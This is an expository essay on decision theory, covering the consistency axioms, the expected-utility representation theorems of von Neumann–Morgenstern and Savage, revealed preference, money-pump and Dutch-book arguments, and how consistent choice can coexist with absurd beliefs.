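# Consistent choice and wider rationality: what the axioms of decision theory demand and what they leave out

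## What does "rational" mean in decision theory, and what else can it mean?

Decision theory studies how people choose, and how they ought to choose, when they care about the outcomes but often cannot be sure of them. Statisticians, economists and philosophers developed most of it in the twentieth century, and much of modern economics is based on it. Decision theorists usually call a person rational if their choices are consistent, meaning that the choices all fit one stable ranking of the options. Ordinary speakers, and many philosophers and psychologists, also expect a rational person to hold beliefs that fit the evidence, learn from experience, and show some skill at working out what to do.

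Martin, an imaginary travelling salesman, makes consistent choices. He prefers a large commission to a free afternoon, and a free afternoon to a small commission, and no one has seen him choose otherwise. He also believes that customers spend more while the moon is waxing, so he saves his best customers for those two weeks. Ten years of his own sales books show no such pattern, and he has read them every January without changing his mind. He visits the twelve towns on his round in alphabetical order, because that is how he wrote them down, and drives about twice as far as he needs to.

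A theorist who looks only for consistency may consider Martin rational, though most other people would find several faults in him. His choices do not conflict with one another. Given his beliefs about the moon, a man who wants commission should save his best customers for the waxing weeks. His route is a harder case because he would rather drive less, and whether it is inconsistent depends on which routes he thinks are open to him.

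### Options, preferences and utility

Decision theory gives some ordinary words narrower meanings. An option is anything a person might choose. Constraints, such as prices, laws and the length of the day, rule some options out. Preferences are the person's ranking of the options, and beliefs are their views about which options are available and what each would lead to. In the rational actor model, a person chooses the option they rank highest among those they believe are available.

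The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, notes that economists treat a person's ranking of options as settled before the choice begins, so they mostly leave out deliberation. He adds that options need full descriptions. Few people prefer coffee to beer in all circumstances. They prefer coffee with cereal at seven in the morning, and beer on a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn. A theorist who wrote down only "coffee" and "beer" would wrongly conclude that they had changed their minds.

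"Utility" misleads more readers than any other word in the field. In Hausman's illustration, Jill lists the things she might choose on lined paper, with better things on higher rows and equally good things on the same row. She then numbers the rows however she likes, so long as higher rows get higher numbers. Her numbering is a utility function. For three rows, 1, 2 and 3 will do, and so will 1, 50 and 51. The numbers record where each option stands and nothing about how much Jill would enjoy it. To say that she maximises utility is to say that she ranks no available option above the one she takes, and she may well rank famine relief above her own dinner. (Choices under risk need numbers with more structure than this, though still not a measure of pleasure.)

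On this model, no preference can be criticized on its own. In an example of Hausman's, Yolanda may prefer blueberries to strawberries, but if she also prefers cherries to blueberries, she ought to prefer cherries to strawberries. The axioms state such requirements exactly. In another of his examples, Peter may prefer a side dish of mouse droppings to one of carrots, and the theorist objects only if Peter also prefers being healthy to being unhealthy and believes that mouse droppings are bad for him.

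### What consistency leaves out

Peter's escape shows how much depends on belief. The political theorist Jon Elster (2007) gives another example in *Explaining Social Behavior*. A man wants to kill his neighbour and believes that the best way to do it is to make a puppet of him and stick a pin through it. Given that belief, making the puppet is the right step, but the belief itself is hardly rational. Elster therefore sets three tests for a rational action. It must be the best one given the person's beliefs, the evidence must support those beliefs as well as possible, and the person must have gathered a sensible amount of evidence. How much is sensible depends on the stakes, so a buyer should gather more evidence before buying a house than before choosing between two equally priced bottles of wine.

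On Elster's account, reasonable beliefs come from handling the available evidence by methods that tend to produce true beliefs over the long run. Such beliefs can still be false, and being correct isn't enough to make a belief reasonable. Elster reports that smokers, like nonsmokers, overestimate the dangers of smoking, but that smokers also play down the risk for self-serving reasons. If the two errors cancelled out, a smoker would believe the same thing as an unbiased observer without having reasoned well.

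Effective learning concerns what happens to beliefs over time. A newcomer to Martin's trade might accept the lunar theory on an older colleague's word, and for a month or so that could be reasonable, but Martin has had ten years to learn from experience. Good problem-solving, by contrast, can fail even when a person has all the facts. Martin's map shows every distance he needs. Twelve towns allow nearly twenty million different round trips, and nobody would expect him to compare them all, but ten minutes with a pencil would have given him a better route than alphabetical order.

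Many people would add reasonable aims as a fourth standard, but philosophers disagree about whether aims can be reasonable or unreasonable at all. David Hume held in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason cannot condemn a desire in itself, even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratch on one's finger. For Hume, a desire is unreasonable only in a derivative sense, when it rests on a false belief about what exists or about which means will work. According to the economist Tyler Cowen's *How Do Economists Think About Rationality?* (2001), philosophers commonly think that economists follow Hume by studying how to use means for given ends without judging those ends. The best-known counterexample to Hume's view comes from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid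 a mild ache on Wednesday. His preferences may be consistent, but Hausman thinks they still seem irrational.

Martin's critics can accept everything Hume held about desires and still think that consistency is too little to ask. The usual reply to anyone who extends Hume's tolerance from desires to beliefs is that beliefs, unlike a taste for beer, can be wrong about the world. The sales books are evidence against the lunar theory whatever Martin wants. Hume himself wrote that a wise man proportions his belief to the evidence.

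### Names for the standards

Scholars have drawn lines like these before, under several pairs of names, and the pairs do not match.

Elster, in *Rationality*, the opening chapter of his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, called consistency the "thin theory" of rationality because it leaves people's beliefs and desires unexamined, except that they must not contradict one another. Elster's consistency covers more than a ranking of options, since the beliefs must agree among themselves and the action must agree with both beliefs and desires. His broad theory also considers the quality of the beliefs and desires. Philippe Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, quotes Elster's reason for looking for a middle way: requiring rational beliefs to be true asks too much, but requiring only consistency "is to demand too little". For desires, Elster's test is autonomy,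 which depends on how the person came to have them. The fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour would do badly on this test. Mongin observes that the part of the programme about beliefs is broad enough to include the whole theory of knowledge, and that Elster admitted leaving it unfinished.

Mongin also distinguishes consistency from maximising, which economists tend to conflate. A woman who can have any sum of money she names, and who always prefers more, has a consistent ranking but no best choice. A theorist can also keep preferences and constraints without assuming that people search for the best option. In Herbert Simon's account of "satisficing", people stop looking once they find an option that is good enough.

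In *From substantive to procedural rationality*, Simon calls behaviour substantively rational when it suits given goals under given conditions, and procedurally rational when it comes from appropriate deliberation. Unlike Elster's broad theory, substantive rationality in Simon's sense does not evaluate the goals themselves. His example is finding the cheapest diet that meets fixed nutritional needs, which has one right answer once the prices and the contents of the foods are known. This is a stricter test than consistency, and Martin's route fails it. Procedural rationality is closer to good problem-solving. Simon illustrates it with the expert chess player, who seldom considers as many as a hundred branches before a move, relies on remembered patterns of pieces, and stops at a move that is good enough.

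Philosophers speak more often of instrumental rationality, which concerns fitting means to ends, and epistemic rationality, which concerns belief. Alfonso Palacio-Vera (2025), in *The emergence of the conception of rationality in mainstream economics*, applies this distinction to an example from the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. Greek sailors rowed and also sacrificed to Poseidon to secure a safe voyage. Both were sensible means given what the sailors believed, but only the rowing rested on a true belief. Palacio-Vera declines to call the sailors irrational, partly because they knew so little about the causes of storms and partly because people do not choose their beliefs. The appeal to their ignorance is persuasive, but the argument about choice would also clear Martin of irrationality, since he did not choose his belief about the moon either.

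Good problem-solving does not fit neatly on either side of this division. A better route would serve Martin's ends, but he lacks the knowledge of which route is short. Instrumental rationality also differs from consistency, because a single trip to the shop can be a poor means to an end, while an inconsistency requires at least two choices.

Some philosophers would replace all these pairs with a single idea, that being rational means responding correctly to reasons. Hausman calls a remark of this kind accurate but unhelpful. John Broome argues against the view in *Reasons and rationality*. One obvious difficulty is that people can be ignorant of the reasons they have. A diner has a strong reason not to eat fish that has gone bad, but eating it is not irrational if nobody at the table could have known.

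### From pleasure to ordering

Economists did not always hold such a minimal view. Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, wrote in 1789 that pain and pleasure determine both what people do and what they ought to do. He thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure that one could in principle calculate. William Stanley Jevons expressed the idea in differential calculus in 1871. Palacio-Vera points out that neither man used the word "rationality" in his main work on the subject, and that Jevons denied any wish to prescribe how people should act. Jevons wrote that economists "treat men not as they ought to be, but as they are".

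Pareto then replaced the quantity of pleasure with a scale of preferences. Lawrence Blume and David Easley (2007), in *Rationality*, date the general acceptance of this step to the 1930s, when economists recognised that they could derive the properties of demand from an ordering of preferences alone. To work out how a shopper will respond to a rise in the price of tea, an economist needs to know which baskets of goods she prefers to which, not how much pleasure she gets from them. Pareto also confined economics to actions that people repeat often, because he expected trial and error to bring their beliefs into line with the facts. According to Palacio-Vera, most of his followers kept the scale of preferences but ignored this restriction.

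In 1938 Paul Samuelson tried to develop a theory of the consumer that did not refer to states of mind, one "freed from any vestigial traces of the utility concept". A shopper who takes one basket when she could have had another reveals a preference, and if her choices do not conflict, an observer can build a whole ranking from them. Palacio-Vera finds economists' first use of "rationality" to mean consistent preferences in the writings of Samuelson and Lionel Robbins from the 1930s and 1940s. In *Modeling Rational Agents* (2005), Nicola Giocoli writes that the economic agent was reduced "to a consistency restriction", and traces this change to Samuelson and to Leonard Savage's later theory of choice under uncertainty.

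Hausman thinks Samuelson adopted so modest a standard because the empiricism of the time made any appeal to unobservable preferences suspect. Blume and Easley give a reason that has held up better. A theorist who assumes only consistency assumes very little about what people want or believe, and so has fewer chances to bring in personal values. They add that economists do not limit themselves to consistency in practice. An economist explaining why an investor bought a share will mention her belief that the price would rise and her wish to be richer. Hausman makes the same complaint using the example of Romeo, who drinks poison beside Juliet because he thinks she is dead. He could have eloped with her but did not, so an observer who inferred his preferences from his choice alone would conclude that he preferred death to eloping with her.

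### Describing choices and recommending them

The word "rational" has a descriptive use and a normative one. Economists who use it descriptively claim that people choose roughly consistently, and make predictions on that basis, while those who use it normatively recommend consistent choice. Jacob Marschak, whom Blume and Easley quote, allowed in 1950 that one could read the theory either way. If experimenters find people with circular preferences, the description is wrong about those people, but the recommendation may survive, just as, in Hausman's comparison, mistakes in arithmetic do not discredit its rules. The recommendation is also not a moral one, and Hausman calls a failure of rationality foolish or self-defeating rather than evil.

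Blume and Easley object when economists confuse arguments about how people should choose with arguments about how they do choose. They say many undergraduate textbooks argue that an inconsistent chooser could end up paying money for nothing, and then present a theory of how consumers behave. The risk of such a loss does not show that people choose consistently. A more relevant argument would be that inconsistent traders lose their money and leave the market, but only market data can support that claim.

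Cowen counts at least five ways of interpreting the assumption of rationality, and finds that the usual one varies by field. Macroeconomists, for instance, apply the word mainly to expectations. Under their hypothesis of "rational expectations", people's forecasts are, on one common definition, correct on average. Blume and Easley call this a misuse of the adjective, because people can act in their interest as they see it without seeing it correctly. An economist who included Martin's lunar belief in a model of consistent choice might predict his diary very well, but one who assumed rational expectations would have ruled the belief out from the start. The advice to "choose what you rank highest, given what you believe" would not correct the belief, so Martin would still wait for the moon.

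## What do the consistency axioms require, and what do the theorems prove?

Decision theorists define consistency with a short list of axioms, which are conditions on a person's preferences or choices. Their representation theorems prove that if someone's preferences meet these conditions, numbers exist that describe those preferences. The list gets longer as the chooser knows less. A shopper comparing baskets of food knows what she will get from each, while a roulette player knows only the odds. Someone betting on a horse race doesn't know even the odds and has to rely on her own opinion of the horses.

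### Certain outcomes

When there is no uncertainty, two axioms are enough, completeness and transitivity. Let A ≽ B mean that a person likes A at least as much as B. Completeness requires A ≽ B or B ≽ A for every pair of options, and if both hold, she is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. If she ranks her options on lined paper, putting tied options on the same row, completeness ensures that every option has a row, and transitivity ensures that no option needs two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* states that, for a finite set of options, a utility function represents a person's preferences if and only if they are complete and transitive.

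Completeness is the easier of the two to doubt. A reasonable person might be unable to compare teaching two more people to read with helping two more people live to sixty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and ask only that she could fill the gaps in her ranking without breaking the other axioms. Economists who define preference by choice avoid the problem, because a person always chooses something, even if she only walks away.

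Economists can't directly observe how a shopper ranks options, so they also state axioms about purchases. The weak axiom of revealed preference requires that a person who chooses one option over another never chooses the second over the first when both are available again. Suppose bread costs 1 and cheese costs 2, and a shopper spends 10 on two loaves and four cheeses. The next week bread costs 2 and cheese costs 1, and she spends 10 on four loaves and two cheeses. She violates the axiom, because each week the basket she bought in the other week would have cost only 8.

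In the first week she could have bought the bread-heavy basket and spent the remaining 2 on more food. If she likes having more, that would have been better than the bread-heavy basket alone, but she still chose the cheese-heavy one, so she must rank the cheese-heavy basket strictly higher. By the same reasoning, her choice in the second week implies that she ranks the bread-heavy basket strictly higher. No fixed ranking of the two baskets can explain both choices, though she may have a good explanation, such as a change of taste or a guest who dislikes cheese.

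The weak axiom rules out only conflicts between two options, so choices can satisfy it and still form a longer cycle. For example, a shopper with 2 to spend buys one bag of fruit a day.

| Day | Apples | Plums | Cherries | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 1 | 3 | apples |
| Tuesday | 3 | 2 | 1 | plums |
| Wednesday | 1 | 3 | 2 | cherries |

On Monday she buys apples when she could have afforded plums, on Tuesday plums when she could have afforded cherries, and on Wednesday cherries when she could have afforded apples. Her purchases put apples above plums, plums above cherries, and cherries above apples. Yet no two of the purchases conflict directly, because she could not have afforded Monday's apples on Tuesday, Tuesday's plums on Wednesday, or Wednesday's cherries on Monday.

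Samuelson thought that the weak axiom was enough to recover a utility function from a shopper's purchases. *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem* (Fostel, Scarf and Todd, 2003) credits Hendrik Houthakker with adding the missing conditions. A proof in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* shows that the weak axiom does suffice if an observer sees what a person would pick from every pair and every trio of options. The person has to pick something from each pair, so her ranking is complete. Suppose she ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z. If she is willing to pick z from the trio, the weak axiom requires her to be willing to pick y too, and if she is willing to pick y, she must also be willing to pick x. So x is always among her picks from the trio, and the ranking is transitive.

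Real data never include every pair and trio. For a finite list of purchases, economists use the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which Hal Varian named and which is equivalent to a condition Sydney Afriat had stated earlier. If some of a shopper's purchases can be arranged in a circle so that she could always have afforded the next basket instead of the one she bought, the axiom requires the two baskets to have cost exactly the same at the prices she faced. It therefore allows ties but rules out the two weeks of bread and cheese, where the alternative was cheaper each time.

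By Afriat's theorem, a finite list of prices and purchases satisfies this axiom if and only if some utility function makes every purchase the best that the shopper could afford. For any basket, the function must rate some other basket close to it as slightly better. Without this condition the result would be trivial, because a function that rates all baskets equally makes any purchase a best one. When the axiom holds, the function can also be chosen to be continuous, to rate more food higher, and to be concave, so that it never rates a blend of two equally good baskets below either of them. A finite list of purchases therefore cannot refute these extra assumptions unless it also violates the axiom.

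It is easy to see that a utility maximiser satisfies the axiom. To prove the converse, Afriat looked for two numbers for each purchase i: a utility level φᵢ and a positive value λᵢ for an extra unit of money. They have to satisfy, for every pair of purchases,

φⱼ ≤ φᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ),

where pᵢ stands for the prices and xᵢ for the basket. In words, basket j can be better than basket i by no more than its extra cost at i's prices, converted into utility. In the bread-and-cheese case the extra cost is −2 both times, so φ₂ ≤ φ₁ − 2λ₁ and φ₁ ≤ φ₂ − 2λ₂. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −2λ₁ − 2λ₂, which is impossible when both λs are positive. When the numbers do exist, the smallest of the expressions φᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(x − xᵢ) serves as the utility of any basket x.

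Fostel and colleagues warn against reading much into a utility function made this way. Suppose the shopper had bought four loaves and three cheeses in the first week, and three loaves and four cheeses in the second. Each week, the basket she bought cost 10 and the other would have cost 11, so she never rejected a basket she could have bought for the same money. If b is the number of loaves and c the number of cheeses, one utility function that explains both purchases is the smaller of b + 2c − 10 and 2b + c − 9, which ranks the second basket higher. The smaller of b + 2c − 9 and 2b + c − 10 explains them just as well but ranks the first basket higher, so her purchases, though consistent, do not reveal which basket she prefers.

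### The money pump

The best-known argument for transitivity is that people with circular preferences can lose money for nothing. Ordinary tastes can produce such preferences. In an example from *Money-Pump Arguments*, a coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and she prefers less sugar when she cannot taste the difference. But she can tell one lump from three, and prefers the sweeter cup. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

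The same book has a story about an academic in 1955 who could be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers the higher rank when the pay differs by $500, but he prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship because it pays $1,000 more. He starts with the full professor's contract. The dean charges him $20 to exchange it for the assistant's contract, $20 to exchange that for the associate's, and $20 to exchange that for the full professor's. He now has the contract he started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same exchanges.

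This version assumes that he prefers each new contract by enough to pay for it, that his preferences stay the same, and that he never looks ahead. If he knows what the dean is planning, he can reason backwards. He would pay for the last exchange, so accepting the second would bring him back to his original contract with less money. He would rather stay an assistant professor, so he refuses the second offer and pays for only one exchange, which he wanted.

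A cleverer dean asks for the money first. For $20, the academic may keep the full professorship and hear no more offers. If he refuses to pay, the dean will offer him the associate's contract for free, and if he refuses that, the assistant's. He knows that he would accept the assistant's contract at the end, because he prefers it to the full professorship, so he would accept the associate's contract at the second offer. If he refuses to pay now, then, he will become an associate professor, and he would rather be a full professor with $20 less. He therefore pays, even though this time he foresaw every offer and could have kept both the professorship and the $20 by refusing all three.

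He could avoid the loss by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and sticking to that plan. The argument rules this out by assuming that only the options still open should guide a choice. Defenders of "resolute choice" reject that assumption and think an earlier plan can be a good reason to turn down something one now prefers. A resolute man does keep his $20, but he does so by acting against a preference he still has when the last offer comes, so this does little to defend the preferences themselves. He might also say that paying for a contract he already had is a different outcome from simply having it, but without some limit on such redescriptions, no choices would count as inconsistent.

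Savage defended transitivity without mentioning money. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, revised from the 1954 edition), he wrote that circular preferences made him "feel uncomfortable in much the same way" as contradictory beliefs did. When he looked at the three preferences in such a circle together, he found that he no longer held at least one of them. Somebody who felt no such discomfort would need a different argument, and Savage admitted that he did not see how to refute a person who preferred their own tastes to the postulates.

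### Known odds

A ranking of guaranteed outcomes is not enough for choosing between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why with two coin tosses. The first gives a prize with utility 2 or 4, averaging 3, and the second gives a prize with utility 0 or 5, averaging 2.5. If the 5 becomes 10, the four prizes stay in the same order, but the second toss now has the higher average. The utilities must therefore represent the distances between prizes as well as their order.

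In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived such numbers from how people rank lotteries with known odds. Let {pA, (1−p)B} be a lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern kept completeness and transitivity and added two axioms.

The first addition is continuity. If a person ranks B no higher than C and no lower than A, continuity requires that some probability p makes her indifferent between B and the lottery {pA, (1−p)C}. Continuity implies that a small enough chance of death is worth taking for $10. Many people reject this, but they would cross a street to pick up a $10 note, which carries a small risk of death. *Money-Pump Arguments* defends the other axioms with money pumps but finds only something close to one for continuity.

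Independence is the axiom that gives expected utility its form. It requires that, for any C and any p above zero,

A ≽ B if and only if {pA, (1−p)C} ≽ {pB, (1−p)C}.

Under the independence axiom, someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a coin toss between tea and cake to a coin toss between coffee and cake. If the coin lands on cake, both tosses give her the same thing, and otherwise the first gives her tea rather than coffee. The usual objection is that a missed prize can affect how she feels about the one she gets. The French economist Maurice Allais devised lotteries over which many people violate the axiom and see nothing wrong with it.

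The theorem follows from the axioms in a few steps. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and we assign Cardiff a utility of 1 and Amsterdam 0. By continuity, some chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the other prize, is as good to her as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that chance is ¾, Bangkok has a utility of ¾. By independence, she can replace Bangkok with this lottery wherever Bangkok appears as a prize, without changing how she ranks anything. A ½ chance of Bangkok and a ½ chance of Amsterdam then becomes a ⅜ chance of Cardiff (½ × ¾) and a ⅝ chance of Amsterdam. She can reduce every lottery over the three cities to some chance of Cardiff in this way, and independence also implies that she prefers a bigger chance to a smaller one. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability.

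Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that a person treats a lottery whose prizes are lotteries as equal to a single lottery that gives the same probability of each final prize. Given that assumption, they prove that her preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if she ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for the same temperatures. Utilities of 1, 4 and 5 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff would serve as well as 0, ¾ and 1.

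These utilities do not measure how happy the trips would make her. Two travellers may rank every lottery over the three cities identically, even if one thinks the cities range from terrible to wonderful and the other thinks they range from bad to quite bad. Both place Bangkok three quarters of the way from the worst city to the best, but their choices do not show how much better the best city is than the worst for either of them.

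### Unknown odds

Most decisions come without odds. Savage's theory covers these by taking the probabilities, as well as the utilities, from the person's own preferences.

One of Savage's predecessors was the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. His *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926 and published after his death (Ramsey 1931), proposed to measure how strongly people believe things by the wagers they would accept. The method starts with a proposition that a person doesn't care about in itself, such as that a coin will land heads. If she doesn't mind whether she gets the better of two prizes on heads or on tails, she believes in heads to degree one half. From that, one can work out her utilities and then her other beliefs. In a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey gave up the psychological interpretation of these degrees and treated them as a condition of consistency on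 people who act to maximise expected utility. Savage drew mainly on the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who developed a similar view of probability.

Savage divides a decision into states, acts and consequences. In his example, a man's wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl for an omelet, and he must decide what to do with a sixth, unbroken egg. The states are the ways the world might be, which the man does not control.

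| Act | If the sixth egg is good | If it is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelet |

Each act amounts to a row of consequences, one for every state. Savage also includes acts that nobody could choose in practice, such as one that yields a six-egg omelet whether or not the sixth egg is rotten. An event is a set of states. The act fBh has the consequences of f if event B happens and those of h otherwise.

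His first postulate, P1, is that ≽ is complete and transitive over all acts.

P2 has the same purpose as independence. It requires that fBh ≽ gBh if and only if fBk ≽ gBk. Suppose two bets both give a bicycle if it rains, but in dry weather one gives a watch and the other a camera. If someone prefers the bet with the watch, she should still prefer it when a piano replaces the bicycle in both. Many authors call P2 the "sure-thing principle", but Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, point out that Savage used that name for an informal idea behind it. He illustrated the idea with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrats would win. The businessman concludes that he should buy without waiting for the result. Savage could not make this idea a postulate because his theory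 did not yet define what it is to know that an event will happen.

P3 requires that a person's preferences between consequences not depend on the state in which they occur. For any consequences x and y, and any event B that the person does not treat as practically impossible, xBh ≽ yBh if and only if x ≽ y. Savage considers someone who must buy either a swimsuit or a tennis racket before a picnic. She prefers the swimsuit, but would prefer the racket if she learned that there was no water nearby. Savage answers that the consequences are experiences, such as a refreshing swim with friends or sitting on a hot beach twiddling a new racket while they swim, rather than owning the swimsuit or the racket. Each experience has the same value to her wherever the picnic turns out to be.

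P4 makes it possible to infer beliefs from bets. If x is a better prize than x′ and y is a better prize than y′, then xAx′ ≽ xBx′ if and only if yAy′ ≽ yBy′. Savage imagines letting a man bet on one of two unopened eggs and paying him a dollar if that egg is good. If the man would rather bet on the brown egg than on the white one, he considers the brown egg more likely to be good, and he should still bet on it when the prize is a penny.

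The other three postulates are more technical. P5 requires that the person strictly prefers at least one act to another. P6 requires that she can divide the world into events so improbable that changing the consequences in any one of them would not reverse a strict preference. Savage thought this easy to accept, because a long enough series of coin tosses produces such events. P7 extends the theory to acts with infinitely many consequences.

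The coin tosses also show how preferences determine probabilities. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible outcomes. Suppose someone regards these as equally likely and would rather bet on rain tomorrow than on any set of 307 outcomes, but would rather bet on any set of 308 than on rain. Her probability for rain is then between 307/1,024 and 308/1,024, or about 0.3, and more tosses would narrow the range. Once every event has a probability, an act is in effect a lottery, and Savage could find the utilities much as von Neumann and Morgenstern had.

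According to his theorem, if a person's preferences over acts satisfy all the postulates, there are a probability P for the states and a utility u for the consequences such that

f ≽ g if and only if Σ P(s)u(f(s)) ≥ Σ P(s)u(g(s)),

where the sums run over all states s. (With infinitely many states, an integral replaces the sum.) Only one P will do, and u is unique except for its zero point and unit. Each sum is the subjective expected utility of an act.

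Savage's theorem yields a unique probability P only because it assumes that each consequence has the same utility in every state. Suppose a woman chooses as if rain and dry weather were equally likely. An observer could explain the same choices by giving her a probability of ⅓ for rain and ⅔ for dry weather, and supposing that everything matters twice as much to her when it rains. Rain would count for ⅓ × 2 and dry weather for ⅔ × 1, which are equal. P3 does not exclude this explanation, because doubling all the utilities in one state leaves their order unchanged. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* objects that assuming the same utilities in every state is a convention that no choice could refute. A person who satisfies the postulates chooses in line with Savage's P, but it takes a further assumption to conclude that P is what she believes.

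### The Dutch book

Ramsey and de Finetti had a more direct argument that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, a property decision theorists call coherence. Their argument uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone believes both a statement and its denial to degree 0.51. If her degree of belief is the price in dollars she will pay for a bet that pays $1 if it wins, she buys both bets for $1.02. Exactly one of them wins, so she gets back $1 and loses two cents.

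Another law is that when two events cannot both happen, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose a bettor gives each of two horses a 0.3 chance of winning the same race, but gives only a 0.5 chance that one of them wins. A bookmaker sells her a $1 bet on each horse for 30 cents, and buys from her, for 50 cents, a $1 bet that one of them wins. If either horse wins, she collects $1 and pays out $1, and if neither does, no money changes hands after the race, so she loses ten cents in every case. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, each bet is fair at her own prices, and only the combination produces a sure loss. If she had instead given more than a 0.6 chance that one of them wins, the bookmaker could have guaranteed her a loss by reversing the bets. A bookmaker cannot guarantee a loss in this way to anyone whose prices obey the laws of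 probability.

The argument assumes that she will both buy and sell at the price her belief suggests, and that agreeing to one bet does not change what she will pay for another. But someone who disapproves of gambling will not bet at all, and a poor woman may reasonably refuse to sell a bet that she could not afford to pay out on. Losing money may also show a fault only in her willingness to bet on a belief, and not in the belief itself. Defenders reply that the two-cent loss only reveals an existing fault, which is that she values the same certain dollar at $1 when someone hands it to her and at $1.02 when it comes as a pair of bets. That seems right, but it counts only against beliefs that are inconsistent with each other. A man who pays 90 cents for a bet that customers spend more under a waxing moon, and 10 cents for a bet that they do not, is safe from every Dutch book.

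### What "as if" means

All these theorems prove that if a person's preferences satisfy the axioms, then numbers exist that represent them. The converse does not hold for Savage's theorem, because someone may maximise subjective expected utility without satisfying every postulate. For example, a cook who distinguishes only two states of the world, a good egg and a rotten one, cannot satisfy P6, even if he maximises expected utility when choosing between the bowl and the saucer.

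Economists say that the person chooses as if she maximised expected utility. The theorem is about preferences, and it does not show that anyone multiplies utilities by probabilities. Similarly, a shopkeeper who works out change by counting up from the price to the value of the banknote hands over the same amount as if he had subtracted. A customer who thinks he subtracts will always predict the change correctly but will be wrong about how he works it out.

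The utilities also don't explain why she chose as she did. Savage starts with preferences and derives the utilities from them, so "she took the umbrella because it had the higher expected utility" only repeats that she preferred taking it. Blume and Easley make a similar point about revealed preference, where the ranking is only another way to describe the choices. An observer who knows only that someone has been consistent so far can't infer anything about what she will choose from a new set of options unless he assumes that she will keep choosing by the same ranking.

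Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, call "as if" a false defence when the best option is extremely hard to compute. They argue that someone whose choices always match the answer to a hard problem must have solved it somehow, even if not by the theorist's method. This objection applies to economists who use "as if" to avoid asking whether real people could satisfy the axioms. The theorems still hold, because they apply only to people who satisfy the axioms, however many there are.

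In *Savage Revisited* (1986), the statistician Glenn Shafer questions the postulates as advice too. Savage meant them chiefly as a way to check his own decisions for consistency, and other people's lapses need not undermine that use. Shafer argues that Savage's case for the advice nevertheless relies on assumptions about people that experiments have refuted.

Someone who satisfies every axiom may still choose badly for herself. Her utilities represent her preferences, and she may prefer things that will make her ill or unhappy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that there are many ways to be consistent, and that surely not all of them involve preferring what serves one's own true ends.

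The probabilities need not fit the evidence either. None of Savage's postulates refers to evidence, and he accepted that two reasonable people who had seen the same evidence might believe the same statement to different degrees. Ramsey had similarly separated the theory of consistent degrees of belief, which he called the "lesser logic", from a larger logic concerned with how people should form their opinions.

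## Can someone with absurd beliefs satisfy every axiom?

In *Rationality of Belief*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004) describe a graduate student who is certain that he is one of the best economists in the world. When he fails his exams, he revises his beliefs exactly as the laws of probability require. But he had assigned zero probability to being a mediocre economist, so he concludes that his professors are not clever enough to appreciate his ideas. The three economists say that he may well satisfy all of Savage's axioms, though most people would call him deluded.

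Some invented numbers show how he reasons. Before the exam, he thinks there is a 0.9 chance that his examiners can recognise a great economist. If they can, he expects to fail with probability 0.05, perhaps because of a headache. If they can't, he expects to fail with probability 0.8. The probability that he fails under good examiners is therefore 0.045 (0.9 × 0.05), and the probability that he fails under bad ones is 0.08 (0.1 × 0.8). Once he has failed, he puts the probability that his examiners are bad at 0.08 / 0.125, or 64%. A second failure raises it to about 97%. He gave his own mediocrity a probability of zero at the start, and no exam result can raise it, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero.

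He can now resit the exam, appeal to the dean or take a job in a bank. Suppose he picks whichever has the highest expected utility, and that each consequence has the same utility for him in every state of the world. His ranking satisfies P1 because every act has a single expected utility. It also satisfies P2, which concerns acts that share some of their consequences. Suppose he would end up working in the bank if the university closed, whether he had chosen to resit or appeal. That consequence adds the same amount to the expected utility of both acts, so replacing it with another shared consequence cannot change which act ranks higher.

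He satisfies P3 too. He would rather be a professor than a bank clerk whether or not it rains, and whether or not his examiners are fools. His delusion only makes him oddly indifferent between two slips of paper, one promising him a professorship if he is mediocre and the other a clerk's job if he is mediocre. He is sure he is not mediocre, so he expects nothing from either. P3 permits this indifference because it exempts events that he treats as practically impossible.

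He satisfies P4 because he would rather bet on his own greatness than on a coin landing heads, whatever the prize. His wish for the professorship is enough to satisfy P5. A long series of coin tosses provides the improbable events that P6 requires, since his opinions about coins are ordinary. P7 requires, roughly, that if one act is at least as good as every consequence another act might bring, it is at least as good as that other act. He satisfies P7 because his totals are averages, and an average cannot be higher than every number that goes into it.

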